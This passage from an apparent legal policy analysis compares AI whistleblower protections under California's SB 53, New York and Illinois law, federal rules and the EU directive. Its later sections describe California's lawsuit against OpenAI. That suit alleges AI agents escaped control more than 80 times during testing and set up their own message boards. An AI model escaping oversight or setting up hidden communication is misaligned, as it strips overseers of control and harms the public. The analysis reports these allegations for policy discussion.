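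This section of the law doesn't protect a researcher who reports concerns to METR or Apollo, however serious her evidence, because a private evaluator isn't a public authority, her supervisor or her colleague. California's general whistleblower law doesn't help either, because it protects reports to government bodies and to people inside the company. She must rely on her company's permission to talk to the evaluator. Anthropic gives its staff broad permission to talk to METR, while OpenAI allows only selected employees to talk to Apollo. If she also writes to the attorney general, the law may protect that letter, but not her conversation with the evaluator.

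In Tomek Korbak's disputed dismissal from OpenAI, SB 53 would not protect his messages to METR as such. It could protect his warnings to managers that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents, if he had reasonable cause to connect those warnings to a catastrophic risk. If he sued and showed that the warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway.

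Contractors are the least protected. Late changes to SB 53 removed them from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This leaves out many useful witnesses, because developers often hire contractors to run safety evaluations and attack models in search of weaknesses. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could try to persuade a court that they are really an employee.

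California's general whistleblower law can stop a testing firm from punishing an employee for going to the authorities, but it doesn't stop the developer from ending the firm's contract. SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators either, even if they help with a government investigation.

### New York, Illinois and the rules for auditors

Arnold and Llerena say that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could therefore fall outside all three states' definitions. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

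New York's older general whistleblower law gives staff broader protection than they would have in California. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law and the danger threatens only one person. A contractor who told a public authority about a dangerous omission would have a much better case in New York than in California. Illinois's general whistleblower law has also covered such dangers since 2025.

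Illinois goes further on audits. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the state's SB 315 as the country's first law to require third-party safety auditors. The California State Assembly analysed a draft of SB 53 that would also have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, after a delay to let the auditing industry grow. The final law requires developers only to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties.

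A mandatory audit gives an outsider a reason to question staff, and a company that refuses to allow this may find it harder to pass. But the audit requirement alone doesn't protect employees who answer. If a safety researcher tells an Illinois auditor that a review omitted her objection, her protection depends on whether the law covers reports to auditors. Legislators who require audits should make this explicit in the law.

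California has also worked on rules for auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have let AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct. AI Central's newsletter *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* reports that the governor signed two bills in September 2026 that create the first state framework for independent AI auditing. The description fits SB 813 and AB 1405, but the newsletter doesn't give the bills' numbers. Enrolment and complaints could make auditors more trustworthy, but neither would define what a developer's employee may tell an auditor.

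### Federal rules that already apply

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, but it has not become law. As introduced, the bill would protect independent contractors as well as current and former employees who report breaches of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to a regulator, the US attorney general, Congress or a supervisor. Someone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract could not force the dispute into private arbitration.

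The bill would close two gaps in California's law by covering contractors and setting no threshold of 50 casualties. It wouldn't protect a conversation with a private evaluator. It would protect someone who assists an investigation by a regulator or Congress, but not someone who wants to join the company's own review.

Until Congress acts, AI workers can use some broader federal rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to stop a person from contacting the commission's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. If a developer hid a serious incident while raising money, an engineer might have evidence that it had misled investors. She would need to report to the commission to be protected from retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act, because the Supreme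 Court held in 2018 that this protection doesn't cover people who complain only inside their company.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also helps contractors. It shields people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This protection doesn't cover disclosures to METR, a private nonprofit, and it doesn't stop a company from ending a contractor's contract.

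### Europe covers more people

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, protects a much wider group than SB 53. It covers employees, former employees, self-employed workers and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation over a report. LawAI considers California's lack of similar protection for family members a weakness, because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

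The directive protects people only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information they reported was true and concerned a breach within the directive's scope. They can report inside the company or go straight to a competent authority. If they later suffer a detriment, the employer has to prove that it acted for justified reasons other than the report.

A contractor with evidence of a misleading incident report is therefore much better protected in Paris than in San Francisco, provided the report could involve a breach of the AI Act. An engineer employed in California would have more trouble using the directive against an American employer, even if her information concerned a model sold in Europe. The directive is applied through the national laws of EU countries, and California employment law would normally govern her dismissal.

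The directive usually doesn't protect staff who report concerns to a private evaluator either. However, it lets employers have an outside organisation run their internal reporting channel, so a developer could appoint an evaluator to receive protected reports. The evaluator would need to keep that work separate from its own research if it wanted to publish.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, has more to do with incident reviews. Besides the deadlines for cybersecurity breaches and other serious harm, it gives signatories two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. A signatory's report to the AI Office should include a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, what contributed to them, and any failure of its safeguards. Signatories should update an unresolved case at least every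 four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

These requirements would make it harder for the company to leave out the altered alarm threshold, because the analysis should cover safeguards that failed. An engineer who knew about the omission could report that specific fact to the AI Office. Under the code, companies should also inform staff of their whistleblower policy every year and not retaliate against workers who give the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. With some exceptions, signatories should also have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. But none of this requires companies to let safety staff help write the root cause analysis or to show it to them before sending it.

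### What California alleges against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and its title page cites the laws behind those claims instead of SB 53. The state's case therefore doesn't depend on the reporting threshold that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet.

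The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that the company told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

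The allegations about the investigation are the most relevant to safety staff. Bonta had served an investigative subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and supplied mostly public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the state still lacked the internal messages that could show who noticed the warning signs and what managers did about them.

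OpenAI's researchers may know what those messages contain. California's general law protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, if they reasonably believe the information shows a breach of law. The law would protect a researcher who held that belief and told Bonta's investigators about the message boards that agents had set up since May.

Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026) says the complaint also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. This needs confirmation, because the accusation does not appear in the complaint's opening pages and neither the Associated Press nor CBS News reports it. The opening pages do blame an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, but that is a different claim, since a company could let staff object freely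 and still overrule them.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said in a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour, and would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general. He also told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

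The state wants court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation it proves. No court has ruled on the claims. If the case continues, the state could seek internal records and question employees under oath, which METR and Redwood had no power to do.

### No right to take part

None of these laws gives safety staff a right to take part in an incident review. SB 53 does not entitle them to join the investigation, see the draft or attach a dissent, and Arnold and Llerena mention no such right in their comparison of the three state laws. The European directive entitles a person who reports a breach to feedback, but not to a role in the inquiry. British safety representatives have more power, because they may inspect the site of an accident.

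SB 53 protects an employee who reports a concern to another covered employee with authority to investigate it, which implies that some safety staff investigate. But the company decides who has that authority and can take it away. If it removed a researcher from a review because she had warned the attorney general, she could argue that this was retaliation. She would have no claim under SB 53 if the company never let her join the review, or removed her because an executive preferred a friendlier reviewer.

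A developer could create an enforceable duty to include safety staff in incident reviews without new legislation. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure. If the framework promised that safety staff could read draft incident reports and send a dissent to the board, breaking that promise would be a violation, and the law would protect covered employees who reported it. The company could withdraw the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.
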